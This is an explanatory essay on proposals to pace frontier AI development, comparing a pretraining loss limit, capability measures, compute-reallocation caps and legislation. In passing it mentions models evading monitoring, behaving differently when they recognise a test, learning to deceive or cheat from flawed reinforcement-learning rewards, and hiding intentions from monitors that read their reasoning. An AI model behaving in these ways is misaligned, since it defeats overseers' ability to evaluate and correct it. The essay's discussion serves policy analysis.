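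Pachocki names four difficulties: loss is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to specific dangerous abilities, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. He leaves the industry to set the first limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that he doesn't say who would judge compliance.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of relying on loss. They appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese summary of his post:

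- Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.
- Companies can cheat at almost no cost. They can change the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

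Lorica also points to Anthropic's concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which is the unused-methods problem discussed earlier.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures. The plan would work alongside Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's second essay on pacing includes a speed limit on self-improvement among its five principles for legislation. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

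These measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but a company can test a model's capability only after training it, whereas it can forecast loss before the run starts. A model may also perform differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. A limit on loss could stop a dangerous run earlier, though it would miss some capable models.

Larsen and colleagues support the loss limit but prefer other ways of slowing down. They think that egregious cheating would probably be discovered, and that companies could improve the standard over time. They worry more that today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They would like the proposal much more if it also limited research into better pretraining methods.

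Their colleagues' main alternative is to limit how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI-driven self-improvement, by a year.

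A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Reducing capabilities research from 64% to 15% of compute cuts the compute it gets by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, that cut puts its research 13 to 16 months behind.

The rule depends on deciding what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen concede that basic accounting would not withstand determined cheating but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

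Governments could also limit the pace of capability growth by law. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would give the government the power to do this. To use that power, regulators would need a measure of capability, and they would face the same choice between loss and tests of finished models.

A national limit could let foreign companies catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that the limit would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies depend on American work, but the effect would be smaller if they found better methods themselves.

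### More time, or methods that are harder to oversee

Supporters of a slowdown argue that every month AI stays at its current level gives researchers time to improve monitoring and governments time to build institutions. Larsen and colleagues think the world is unready in several ways, from security at AI companies to society's preparation for self-improving AI. On this view, an imperfect limit is better than none, and companies can add to it later.

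Critics of limiting only pretraining reply that companies would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to deceive or cheat. Ivanov's estimate comes from a period without any limit, so if companies redirected their efforts, progress under a limit could be more than half as fast as without one. Safety researchers would then have less time than expected and models that are harder to study.

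Kaplan's evidence about flawed environments makes this a serious concern. It shows that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not how much more of it companies would do under a limit, and they already had strong reasons to expand it. Lower loss may also weaken oversight, since Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become less effective as base models improve. A weaker base model has to write out more of its reasoning to solve a hard problem, which gives monitors more to read. Limiting how low loss can go could therefore make some models easier to monitor, as long as reinforcement learning doesn't teach them to hide their intentions in what they write.
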